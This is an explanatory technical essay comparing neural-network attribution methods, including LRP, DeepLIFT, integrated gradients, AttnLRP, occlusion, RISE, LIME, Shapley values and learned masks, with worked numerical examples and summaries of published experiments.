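For a ReLU, σ(z)/z equals the function's slope, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, LRP with the ε rule is therefore the same as gradient × input, apart from the tiny effect of ε. If a network has no biases and its nonlinearities output zero for an input of zero, a baseline of zero makes every z′ zero. DeepLIFT's slope then also becomes σ(z)/z, so DeepLIFT matches LRP.

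Integrated gradients gives the same scores as the other three methods when both conditions hold. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number doesn't switch any neuron on or off. The gradient is therefore the same everywhere on the line from zero to the input, so its average along that line equals the gradient at the input.

LRP with the ε rule therefore cannot explain a plain ReLU network better than gradient × input does. If an experiment finds a difference between LRP and gradient × input, it must come from something else, such as another propagation rule or the treatment of biases. Biases alone can have a large effect. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 11, gradient × input and the ε rule both give x a score of 11, while DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both give it 1. Comparing these methods is thus partly a test of whether the constants inside a network should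 receive their own shares of the prediction.

The nonlinearity matters too, because a sigmoid outputs 0.5 for an input of zero. This makes σ(z)/z about 50 at z = 0.01, although the sigmoid's true slope is never more than 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε rule failed to give meaningful scores on networks with sigmoids. DeepLIFT's scores correlated very highly with those of integrated gradients on most of their networks, so DeepLIFT is often a good substitute for integrated gradients, and it is faster. It does worse on networks that multiply features together, including a recurrent network they trained on film reviews. In the two-feature example, DeepLIFT gives x₁ a score of 3 · 2/3 · 2 = 4 and x₂ a score of 2 · 1 · 2 = 4. These add up to 8, so DeepLIFT doesn't satisfy completeness here, although it was designed to.

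Sundararajan and colleagues also object that LRP and DeepLIFT violate implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. For example, ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂) are the same function when x₂ is not negative. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first version but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because it uses only the gradients of the function as a whole.

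The objection is weaker against the ε rule. If the rule gives biases a share of the prediction, it equals gradient × input in any ReLU network and gives 3 and −1 for both versions. It violates the requirement if it gives biases no share, or if the network contains operations other than weighted sums and ReLUs.

### Rules for attention layers

Transformers, which include today's language models and many image models, contain such operations. In an attention layer, each token of a text or patch of an image takes in information from the others. The layer computes three vectors for each token, called its query, key and value, and stacks them in the tables Q, K and V. It matches queries with keys to get a score for every pair of tokens, converts the scores into weights A and outputs a weighted sum of the values:

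A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), output = A · V

The constant d is the length of the key vectors. The weights here depend on the input, whereas the ε rule assumes they are fixed. CP-LRP, an adaptation from 2022, treats them as fixed anyway and sends all relevance through the values. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that the early implementations also applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks.

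In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object that CP-LRP ignores how the attention weights are computed, and they derive rules for every step. When a layer multiplies two numbers, each receives half of the product's relevance. In the two-feature example, the output is 4, so each factor receives 2. The second factor passes its 2 on to x₂. The first factor is x₁ − 1, or 3 − 1, so the ε rule gives 3 to x₁ and −1 to the bias. The feature scores of 3 and 2 are half of those from gradient × input, which assigns the whole product to each factor. Together with the bias's −1, they add up to the output of 4.

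For the softmax, AttnLRP uses the tangent at the actual scores. If token i has the score zᵢ and the weight sᵢ, the relevance Rᵢ that arrived at the weight becomes

zᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ)

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, giving softmax weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and 1 unit of relevance arrives at the first weight. Only 2 · (1 − 0.88), or about 0.24, goes back to the scores. Achtibat and colleagues assign the rest to a hidden bias because a softmax outputs equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. This is reasonable, but the split between the two scores is somewhat arbitrary. Adding 10 to both leaves the weights unchanged but changes the scores' shares from about 0.24 and 0 to about 1.43 and −1.19.

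Transformers also rescale their activations at many points. A linear approximation of this step at the actual input would lose almost all the relevance to the bias term, so AttnLRP, like CP-LRP, passes relevance through the step unchanged.

Achtibat and colleagues count relevance in a bias as preserved, because one can treat the bias as an extra neuron. But any relevance in a bias leaves less to divide among the input features. *HiLRP* (2026) measured the fraction of relevance left in vision transformers and found 0.29 with AttnLRP's softmax rule and 0.82 with CP-LRP. It therefore uses CP-LRP by default, even though the softmax rule located objects better on one of the models.

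In Achtibat and colleagues' own tests, AttnLRP scored highest on both language models and a vision transformer. For the vision transformer, they removed image patches from least to most relevant, then in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves. Integrated gradients scored 1.54 and CP-LRP with the ε rule scored 2.53. Replacing the ε rule with the γ rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions, raised CP-LRP to 6.06, while AttnLRP with the γ rule reached 6.19. The rule for ordinary layers therefore mattered much more on this model than the treatment of attention.

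*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting the credit for a product equally between its two factors violates implementation invariance. Take the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the 4 gets half of the total and the shares are 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the shares are 12, 6 and 6. The paper also compares two simplified attention networks without a softmax, which have the same weights but multiply in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, compared with 1 for integrated gradients. In ordinary attention, the softmax comes between the two products, so they can't be reordered this way, and the size of the problem in full transformers remains an open question.

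Later work has extended the rules and put them to new uses. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for basic operations instead of whole layers, so that they carry over to new architectures, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds relevance for token positions. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP to forecasting models as gradient × input, with a modified gradient that takes one backward pass. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules while a model is answering, to reduce false statements about images and other inputs. *RelP* (2025) uses LRP to search for circuits, the parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour.

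### The choice of path

Integrated gradients avoids the arbitrary splits inside the network, but its attributions depend on the path from the baseline to the input. Completeness holds for any piecewise smooth path between the two points. In the two-feature example, raising x₁ to 3 first and then x₂ to 2 gives the whole output of 4 to x₂, because the output stays at zero until x₂ moves. Raising x₂ first gives all 4 to x₁. The straight line gives 8/3 to x₁ and 4/3 to x₂. All three divisions sum to 4.

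Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the simplest path and the only one that preserves symmetry, meaning that two features get equal shares if they have interchangeable roles in the function and equal values in both the input and the baseline. The uniqueness claim is false, as *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) both show with counterexamples. In the second paper's counterexample, a feature that must change by a total of c has completed a fraction t^(c²) of that change at time t. Two features with equal changes move together, so the path treats them alike. But if one must change by 1 and the other by 0.5, they have completed 50% and 84% of their changes at t = 0.5, so the path is curved.

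*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* describes its counterexample as artificial and argues against giving up straight lines without a justification. That is a fair reply, but it supports the straight line as a convention, not as the only correct choice.

Several methods have a rationale for using another path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Guided IG, which first moves the features with small gradients to avoid regions where the slopes are noisy, and Blur IG, which gradually sharpens a blurred image. Sarpong and Commey's survey notes that Guided IG keeps completeness but gives up symmetry. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) use the model's slopes to define distances between inputs and follow the shortest paths. Completeness alone would allow shares of 1,004 and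 −1,000 for a difference of 4, so they propose a stricter condition that rules out such cancellation, and prove that only the shortest paths meet it under their definition of distance.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that even on a fixed path, methods differ in how they divide the output change at each small step among the features. Integrated gradients divides it roughly in proportion to the slopes, and a method called IDGI divides it in proportion to their squares. Any weights that add up to one preserve completeness, so a correct total is weak evidence that the individual shares are right.

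Another objection is that the path runs through unnatural inputs. With a black baseline, the points on the line are darker copies of the photograph, which still resemble real images. In other kinds of data, the points may make no sense. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) studies models of genetic data, where each position can take only a few values and a genotype halfway between two people's is not one that anyone has. Rounding every position to a valid value does not solve this, because there may be nobody with that combination of values. The paper instead builds the path from genotypes of people in the study. For images, some methods keep the path close to real data with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images.

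Gradient × input and LRP run the model only on the real input, and DeepLIFT adds only the reference, so the objection does not apply to them directly. Instead, they extrapolate over the region between the input and the reference, which is why gradient × input gave a total of 10. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that Shapley values cause artefacts by mixing features of the input and the baseline. Their own half-dark images might cause artefacts for the same reason, though they are probably less strange than a photograph with a random half of its pixels blacked out.

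### How much the axioms settle

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that, for smooth functions, every method that meets completeness and two other common requirements equals gradient × (input − baseline) plus a remainder. One of these two, which they call sensitivity, is that a feature the function never depends on gets a score of zero. The other, linearity, is that the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores.

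The proof starts by splitting the function into its tangent at the input x and whatever is left over, R:

f(z) = f(x) + Σᵢ (zᵢ − xᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ + R(z)

By linearity, one can attribute each term separately. The first is a constant, so it gives nothing to anyone. Each term in the sum depends on a single feature. Sensitivity gives the other features zero for that term, and completeness gives this feature the entire change between the baseline and the input. The score of feature i is therefore

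(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂f/∂xᵢ + the score of feature i for R

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also show that when all features lie between 0 and 1, the size of the remainder is at most ½ · L · n · M, where n is the number of features, M is the function's greatest curvature and L limits how strongly a change in the function can affect the method's scores. If the function is linear, M is zero and all such methods agree exactly.

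The bound is less informative for large networks. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so the curvature would have to be tiny for the bound to be informative. The curvature of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere but unlimited at the kinks. Taimeskhanov and Garreau avoid the kinks by smoothing the network slightly, but the less they smooth, the larger M becomes.

Integrated gradients has no finite L. The function 0.001 · sin(10,000 · (x₁ − x₂)) never exceeds 0.001, yet integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the two features scores of 10 and −10. A more direct argument works for this method. If the slopes barely change along the path, their average must be close to the final slope.

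Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness and sensitivity are too restrictive. For strongly curved functions, it seems at least as fair to call them too permissive, because different paths gave x₁ shares of 0, 8/3 and 4 of the same output while satisfying all three requirements. When the model is nearly linear, the axioms determine the answer and the choice of method hardly matters, but otherwise someone has to justify that choice on other grounds.

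Taimeskhanov and Garreau instead keep only linearity. They choose scores for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and build other functions from these. With one natural choice of these scores and two features between 0 and 1, each feature's score is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies over its whole range. This method needs no baseline or path, but for f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ it gives x₂ a score of 0.5, although x₂ has no effect on the output.

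## The case for removal: measuring what happens when a feature is taken away

Completeness lets users check the total of a decomposition, but not the individual shares. On the removal view, a feature contributes whatever the output loses without it, so anyone who can run the model can check each score separately. The simplest method of this kind is occlusion, which replaces one feature with a baseline value, such as zero or grey, and records the drop in output:

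Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced)

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except for one circumstance. Psychologists call this kind of thinking a subtractive counterfactual. Covert and colleagues suggest that this is why so many researchers have built explanation methods on removal, often without referring to psychology.

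Occlusion needs no access to a model's weights or gradients, so it works on models that users can only query over the internet. It also works on decision trees, where gradients are useless because the output changes in steps, which makes the slope zero almost everywhere.

The scores need not add up to the model's output, though. The last section's example, ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), has an output of 4 at (3, 2). Removing either feature lowers the output to 0, so both get a score of 4 and the total is 8. An insurer could not use such scores to split up a $900 premium, but each score still correctly measures the effect of removing that feature alone.

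### The sliding grey square

The classic version is Zeiler and Fergus's grey-square experiment in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They moved a grey square across an image and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable label. Plotting the probability at each position gives a map whose low values mark the parts of the image that the prediction depends on.

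In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when a square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, recalls that such results were surprising at the time, because it was not at all clear that a dog classifier would depend on any small part of the picture.

Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the activity of the feature map that was most active for the uncovered photograph. A feature map is a grid of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places. In a picture of a car, this map responded most to the text on the car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. In another picture, the most active map responded to faces, while the output depended on a dog. These cases are a good reason to measure removal directly, because a strong response inside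 the network doesn't show that the output depends on it.

The main practical drawback of removal is that it is slow. A 224 × 224 image divides into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so occlusion needs 196 extra forward passes, while a gradient needs one backward pass. Overlapping squares take longer. For a comparison in *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) moved a 64-pixel square 8 pixels at a time, which gives 441 positions in an image of this size. Removing every pixel separately would take 50,176 forward passes. Ancona and colleagues note that perturbation methods can take hours for a single image.

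The runs are independent, so a computer can do many of them at once. A method called CXPlain saves time in another way, by training a second model to predict the occlusion scores. That model can explain a new input in a single forward pass, but its scores are only predictions of what removal would show.

### Where occlusion and the gradient part

Ancona and colleagues' rule that a contribution equals a feature's value times its average slope describes occlusion exactly, and the proof is short. Hold all the other features at their actual values, and let g(t) be the output when feature i has the value t. With a baseline of zero, the occlusion score is g(xᵢ) − g(0). By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this is the integral of the slope g′ from 0 to xᵢ. An integral equals the length of the interval times the average value over it, so

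f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) = xᵢ · (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ as xᵢ alone goes from 0 to its actual value)

The plain gradient is the slope at the end of this interval. Unlike occlusion, it is not averaged over the interval or multiplied by xᵢ.

Multiplying by the feature's distance from the baseline matters most when the feature is at the baseline. If an investor has no money in the second investment, the slope there is still 10, but the occlusion score is 0 because there is nothing to remove. Averaging the slope makes a difference when the slope changes between the baseline and the input. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient is 0, but the average slope from 0 to 2 is ½, so the occlusion score is 2 · ½ = 1.

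Gradient × input multiplies each feature's value by the slope at the input, while occlusion multiplies it by the average slope between 0 and that value. In the two-feature example, the slope for x₂ is 2 from 0 to 2, so both methods give x₂ a score of 4. The slope for x₁ is 0 up to x₁ = 1 and 2 from 1 to 3, which averages 4/3. Occlusion therefore gives x₁ a score of 3 · 4/3 = 4, while gradient × input gives it 3 · 2 = 6.

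Gradient × input uses the slope at the input rather than the average slope as a pixel is removed, but the difference is sometimes small. On a small digit classifier, Ancona and colleagues found that gradient × input approximated occlusion better than the other gradient-based methods. They take this as a sign that each pixel's slope was close to its average.

Integrated gradients also averages slopes, but it moves all the features together. It gave x₁ only 8/3 because x₂ is small for much of the path, which makes the slope for x₁ small too. Covering a patch is an intermediate case, because the pixels in the patch move together while the rest of the image stays fixed. By completeness, the drop in output equals the sum of the integrated gradients computed with the covered image as the baseline. A one-pixel patch gives the identity above, and a patch as large as the image gives the total that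 integrated gradients divides among all the pixels.

### The size of the patch

The size of the patch can therefore greatly change the result. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of one photograph with grey squares of several sizes, and only the larger squares produced maps that focused on the main subject. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, did the same for a photograph that a network labelled "matchstick" with a probability of 0.535, and the area of positive evidence around the flame grew with the patch.

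Some of this growth comes from the measurement itself. A square p pixels wide overlaps an object 30 pixels wide at 30 + p − 1 horizontal positions. If the prediction depends only on that object and the map plots each drop at the square's position, the object can look 34 pixels wide with a 5-pixel square and 93 with a 64-pixel one.

Petsiuk and colleagues point out that blurring a small region of an image often has little effect on a good classifier, because the surroundings supply the missing detail. An important region can then get a low score because the patch was too small to hide it.

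*SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025), which explains models that diagnose machine faults, describes larger patches as faster and coarser but no less correct. This is true as long as users read the score as belonging to the whole patch rather than to each pixel in it. Halving the side of a patch quadruples the number of runs. For models that process images at the pixel level, *Interpreting Low-level Vision Models with Causal Effect Maps* (2024) recommends a grid of 32 × 32 patches, which means 1,024 removals per image.

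A pixel's score can also combine several measurements. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) scores each pixel by the average drop over all the 5 × 5 squares that contain it. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) centres squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels on every pixel and averages the three drops. This second method would take about 150,000 runs on a 224 × 224 image. Presumably because of the computation required, the study used it on all its images for only one version of each architecture, and on only a small sample of images for all 60 versions.

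Bau adds that the shape is also arbitrary, since the question doesn't require a square. These choices are easy to overlook in published comparisons. Bansal and colleagues found that many attribution maps changed dramatically with such settings, but that accuracy scores averaged over a dataset did not show these changes. A method with a good average score can still give a misleading map for the one image a user cares about.

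### Averaging over many removals

Occlusion tests a feature only while all the others are present. Other methods remove many different combinations of features and average the results.

Petsiuk and colleagues' method, RISE, covers random parts of the image. It starts with a 7 × 7 grid and switches each cell on or off with equal probability. It then enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, which blurs the edges between cells, and crops it at a random position. Multiplying the image by this mask darkens the parts that are off. After N masks, the score of a pixel is the average output weighted by how visible the pixel was:

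score = Σ f(masked image) · (mask value at the pixel) / (N · average mask value)

Petsiuk and colleagues built their masks on a coarse grid because switching single pixels on and off can change the output erratically, as adversarial attacks do, and would allow far too many possible masks for a sample to represent. Even with this grid, they used 8,000 masks per image for ResNet50 and 4,000 for another network.

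In one of their examples, ResNet50 detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, which the network had apparently mistaken for a cow. They also compared RISE with the sliding square by deleting pixels in order of score, highest first, and measuring the area under the class probability curve, where lower is better. For ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs, RISE scored 0.108 and the sliding square 0.142. But RISE used about 18 times as many runs, and its maps were sometimes noisy, especially for objects of varying sizes.

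A RISE score is the average output when a pixel is visible, not the difference the pixel makes. If we keep each investment in the investment model with probability ½, the first scores $105,000 plus half of $10,000, or $110,000, and the second scores $10,000 plus half of $105,000, or $62,500. A third investment that earned nothing would still score $57,500. These scores rank the investments correctly but do not measure their contributions. Subtracting the average output when the feature is absent corrects this, giving $105,000, $10,000 and zero. Covert and colleagues identify the corrected score as the Banzhaf value, which political scientists use to measure voting power.

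LIME fits a simple model to the results of the removals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide an image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. They grey out random sets of superpixels, run the classifier on each altered image, and look for weights that predict its output from which superpixels are present:

f(altered image) ≈ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

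zᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is present and 0 if it is grey. The fit gives more importance to images closer to the original and uses a limited number of superpixels, ten in the paper's image example. The fitted weights are the attribution scores.

For text, LIME removes words. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME gave high scores to the header words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier would therefore probably do much worse on text without these headers.

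LIME can only find effects that its features can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no set of missing superpixels can explain. Its weighted sum also fits the model badly if the features interact strongly. LIME also samples at random, and Bansal and colleagues got different maps for the same prediction by changing only the random seed.

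### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint project among the participants. Let u(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present, and let d be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · (u(S with i added) − u(S))

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The difference in parentheses is the effect of adding feature i to S. The fraction in front is the share of all d! possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, so the Shapley value is the effect of adding feature i, averaged over all orders.

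Two features can be added in only two orders. In the example with an output of 4, x₁ adds nothing if it comes first, because x₂ is still zero, and adds 4 if it comes second, so its average contribution is 2. The average for x₂ is also 2, so the scores add up to 4, whereas the occlusion scores added up to 8.

Shapley values satisfy completeness because, in any order, the changes from adding features one at a time sum to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none. Covert and colleagues list several other properties, such as equal scores for features that always add the same amount, and note that only Shapley values have all of them. This uniqueness holds for a given u, but it doesn't determine how to remove features, which is what defines u.

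Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every possible set of present features, and d features form 2ᵈ sets. A table with 20 columns needs about a million outputs. An image with 196 patches needs about 10⁵⁹, compared with 197 for occlusion. In practice, software estimates the values from a sample of sets or feature orders. For decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the tree structure to avoid the exponential growth in computation.

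Occlusion and Shapley values are both special cases of LIME's linear fit if one drops the limit on the number of features and adds a constant term. Covert and colleagues prove that the methods differ in how they weight the altered inputs. Occlusion counts only the original input and the inputs with one feature missing. Banzhaf values count every set equally, and Shapley values use a third weighting. Choosing between these methods therefore largely means deciding how much each combination of missing features should count.

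### Three choices behind every removal method

Covert and colleagues describe 26 existing methods as combinations of three choices: how to remove features (for example, by setting them to zero or by averaging over values from other examples), which output to measure, and how to summarise the results. These choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues recombined them to create and compare more than 60 new methods.

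| Method | Removal | Output | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zero | Prediction | Drop when one feature is missing |
| CXPlain | Zero | Error on this example | Rise when one feature is missing |
| RISE | Zero | Prediction | Average when the feature is present |
| LIME for images | Grey or another default | Prediction | Weights of a linear fit |
| KernelSHAP | Average over values from the dataset | Prediction | Shapley value |
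| Permutation test | Average over values from the dataset | Error on the whole dataset | Rise when one feature is missing |

The sign of a feature's score can depend on which output is measured. In the photograph of the sheep, covering the black one would lower the probability of "cow", so the black sheep gets a positive score for that prediction. But covering it would also make the answer more accurate, so a method that measures error would give it a negative score.

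The scale of the output matters too. Suppose removing a patch halves the odds of a class whose probability is 0.999. The probability falls only to 0.998, which hardly shows on a map. On a log-odds scale, the drop is 0.69, the same as when removing a patch halves the odds of a class whose probability is 0.5. The PredDiff method uses log-odds.

### Duplicated evidence

The main objection to occlusion is that it misses repeated evidence. If a photograph shows two roosters, covering either one leaves the other in view. The probability of "rooster" hardly changes, so both birds get scores near zero even though the prediction depends on them. Covert and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time can produce the same error for whole groups of correlated features.

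Ancona and colleagues compared integrated gradients with single-pixel occlusion on a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, but occlusion did not. When the researchers removed pixels in the order of each method's scores, the occlusion order changed the output faster at first, but the integrated gradients order had the larger effect after about 20 pixels. Their explanation is that no single pixel in the middle matters much, because the others still show that the space is empty, but removing several together lowers the output.

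Occlusion gives both roosters low scores because the prediction survives the loss of either one alone. Those scores are reasonable for judging whether one particular feature was necessary, but they don't much help someone who wants to know why the model predicted "rooster".

Larger patches solve the problem when the duplicates are next to each other, but they make the map coarser. If the roosters stand in opposite corners, a square that hides both would hide most of the picture. One could instead remove every pair of the 196 patches, but this takes 19,110 runs, and removing every set of three takes more than 1.2 million.

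RISE and Shapley values deal with distant duplicates by averaging over many altered images. Some of these images hide one rooster, and in those the other makes a large difference, so both get some of the credit. This takes thousands of runs, and no one can check the resulting score by covering one part of the picture and running the model again. Many of the runs also use images with about half of their content missing, so the scores depend heavily on what fills the gaps.

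## The case for learned masks: finding the smallest evidence that keeps or destroys a prediction

Learned masks explain a prediction with a region of the input. Some methods look for the smallest region that is enough to keep the prediction, and others look for the smallest region whose removal destroys it. In the photograph of two roosters, one bird is enough to keep the prediction, but both must be removed to destroy it. A separate score for each feature cannot show that either bird would have been enough on its own. In the two-feature example, ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), keeping the output of 4 takes both features, but removing either one reduces it to 0. Knowing both regions therefore shows whether pieces of evidence can replace each other or depend on each other.

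An image has too many possible regions to test each one, so most learned-mask methods search with gradients, which requires access to the model's derivatives.

### Deletion and preservation

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, write both searches as optimisation problems. They give every pixel a mask value m between 0, which deletes the pixel, and 1, which keeps it. Let x(m) be the altered image and f the probability of the chosen class. Deletion looks for the mask that minimises

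f(x(m)) + λ · Σ (1 − m)

and preservation looks for the mask that minimises

−f(x(m)) + λ · Σ m

The sums are over the whole mask. The deletion objective favors a low probability and penalizes each deleted pixel by λ. The preservation objective favors a high probability and applies the same penalty to each pixel kept.

The first step of the search uses the gradient × input scores. Suppose the mask multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by mᵢ, so that mᵢ = 0 deletes the pixel. When every mask value is 1, the chain rule gives the slope of the output with respect to mᵢ as xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the gradient × input score. The optimiser then changes the mask slightly, computes new slopes at the altered image and repeats this several hundred times.

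Repeating the steps does not fully solve saturation. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the slope is zero at m = 1, so a small reduction in m does not lower the output and the deletion search does not move. Preservation does better because its penalty lowers m until the output starts to fall, at m = ½. To avoid the flat region, Fong and Vedaldi start deletion from a blurred circle in the middle of the image, just large enough to produce 99% of the drop in output that blurring the whole image would cause.

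The method can replace deleted pixels with a constant colour, random noise or blur, and most experiments used blur. Lower mask values give stronger blur, up to a standard deviation of 10 pixels. The optimiser adjusts a coarse mask of 28 × 28 cells, which the method enlarges and smooths to fit the image. A second penalty in the objective adds up the cubed differences between neighbouring cells. A jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to this penalty, while ten steps of 0.1 add only 0.01 in total, so the penalty favours gradual edges. During the search, the method shifts the image at random by up to three pixels so that the result does not depend on exact alignment.

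The search takes 300 steps, with λ set to 0.0001. Leaving the smoothness penalty aside, fully blurring a cell is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability by more than 0.0001.

Users can check a mask by blurring the region and running the classifier again. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred each by hand, blurring the spoon lowered the probability more. The training images for this class seem to contain more spoons than jars, so the classifier had probably learned an unintended association. In a photograph of a truck, another attribution method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

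### Fixing the area

The result depends on λ, and there is no natural exchange rate between probability and pixels. A higher λ gives a smaller region, but nothing in the objective shows which of the two masks is the better explanation. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, replace the trade-off with a fixed area. For each area a, they look for

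mₐ = the smooth mask of area a that gives the highest f(x(m))

where f is now the logit. They then take the smallest area whose best mask scores at least as high as the full image:

a* = the smallest a for which f(x(mₐ)) ≥ f(x)

The mask at a* is an extremal perturbation, which means that it reaches the threshold and no smaller mask does. This holds only if the search finds the best mask for each area, which gradient descent cannot guarantee. Fong and colleagues also normally tried only six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, so a* is accurate only to within the gap between neighboring areas.

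To fix the area, the method sorts the mask values and penalizes their squared differences from a list of zeros followed by ones, with as many ones as pixels to keep. For a four-pixel mask that should keep half its pixels, the target list is 0, 0, 1, 1. The values 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 sort to 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and their squared differences add up to 0.1. Four values of 0.5 cover the same total area, but their squared differences add up to 1, so the penalty also discourages half-blurred pixels. Each area takes 1,600 steps, so all six take 9,600, each with a forward and a backward pass. Even RISE, with its 8,000 forward passes, needs less computation.

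In one photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% or so of the image scored higher than the entire image, and blurring about 20% lowered the score roughly as far as blurring everything. The first result makes it hard to treat such a region's score as its share of the prediction. If the region alone scores 22 and the full image scores 20, revealing the rest lowers the score by 2, and the region's "share" is 110%. The region supports the class in the sense that it suffices when the rest is blurred. But the full-image score also depends on the rest of the animal and its surroundings, including whatever counted against "porcupine", which the mask leaves out. The search also picks the highest-scoring mask it can find, so some of the excess may reflect a favourable combination of sharp and blurred areas.

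Fong and colleagues also tested whether larger masks score at least as high as smaller ones, and found that they do for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. The test covers only areas below a*, where the score has not yet reached that of the full image, so the result does not conflict with the porcupine example. The test is also easy for many images. Only one of the six standard areas is smaller than 10%, so an image whose a* is 10% has no two masks to compare.

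*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) optimises a mask to preserve the model's original output instead of raising it as far as possible. It measures the difference by squared error, so a score above the original also counts as an error. It defines a region as sufficient only in combination with the content that replaces the other pixels, a qualification that applies to every preservation mask.

*DD-CAM* (2026) looks for minimal sufficient regions without optimising a continuous mask. It uses delta debugging, a method for shrinking an input that crashes a program by repeatedly removing pieces and rerunning the program. *DD-CAM* removes units of a late layer, such as the tokens that represent image patches, and stores the results of the earlier layers so that only the later ones have to run each time. Delta debugging normally guarantees that removing any single remaining unit would change the prediction,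 but a smaller sufficient set may still exist.

### When sufficient and necessary regions differ

Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested the deletion and preservation objectives on image classifiers and found that deletion generally marks fewer pixels. They reason that destroying the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than maintaining it. If so, image classifiers behave more like the product of two features, where removing one is enough to destroy the prediction, than like the photograph of two roosters.

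The pattern does not hold everywhere. In *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, Enguehard (2023) generated 1,000 artificial series, each with three features and 200 time steps. At each step, a hidden state determined whether the label depended on the second or third feature; the first never mattered. A network learned to predict the labels, and Enguehard compared the masks with the entries that had produced those labels. Precision is the fraction of marked entries that mattered, and recall is the fraction of relevant entries that the mask marked. Both figures summarise performance over a range of thresholds.

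| Objective | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | 0.885 | 0.781 |
| Deletion | 0.346 | 0.863 |

Here deletion found more of the relevant entries than preservation did, but it was less precise because it also marked many irrelevant ones. This does not cleanly compare necessity with sufficiency, though. Enguehard found it hard to specify how far deletion should push the output from its original value, so the deletion objective instead pulled the output towards the model's prediction for an input of zeros. This is a more specific requirement than ending the original prediction, and Enguehard suggests that it may explain the poor precision.

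Enguehard also points out that masks under either objective do not show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. A mask value of 0.5 means that the pixel is half blurred or half replaced, not that it contributes a particular amount to the output.

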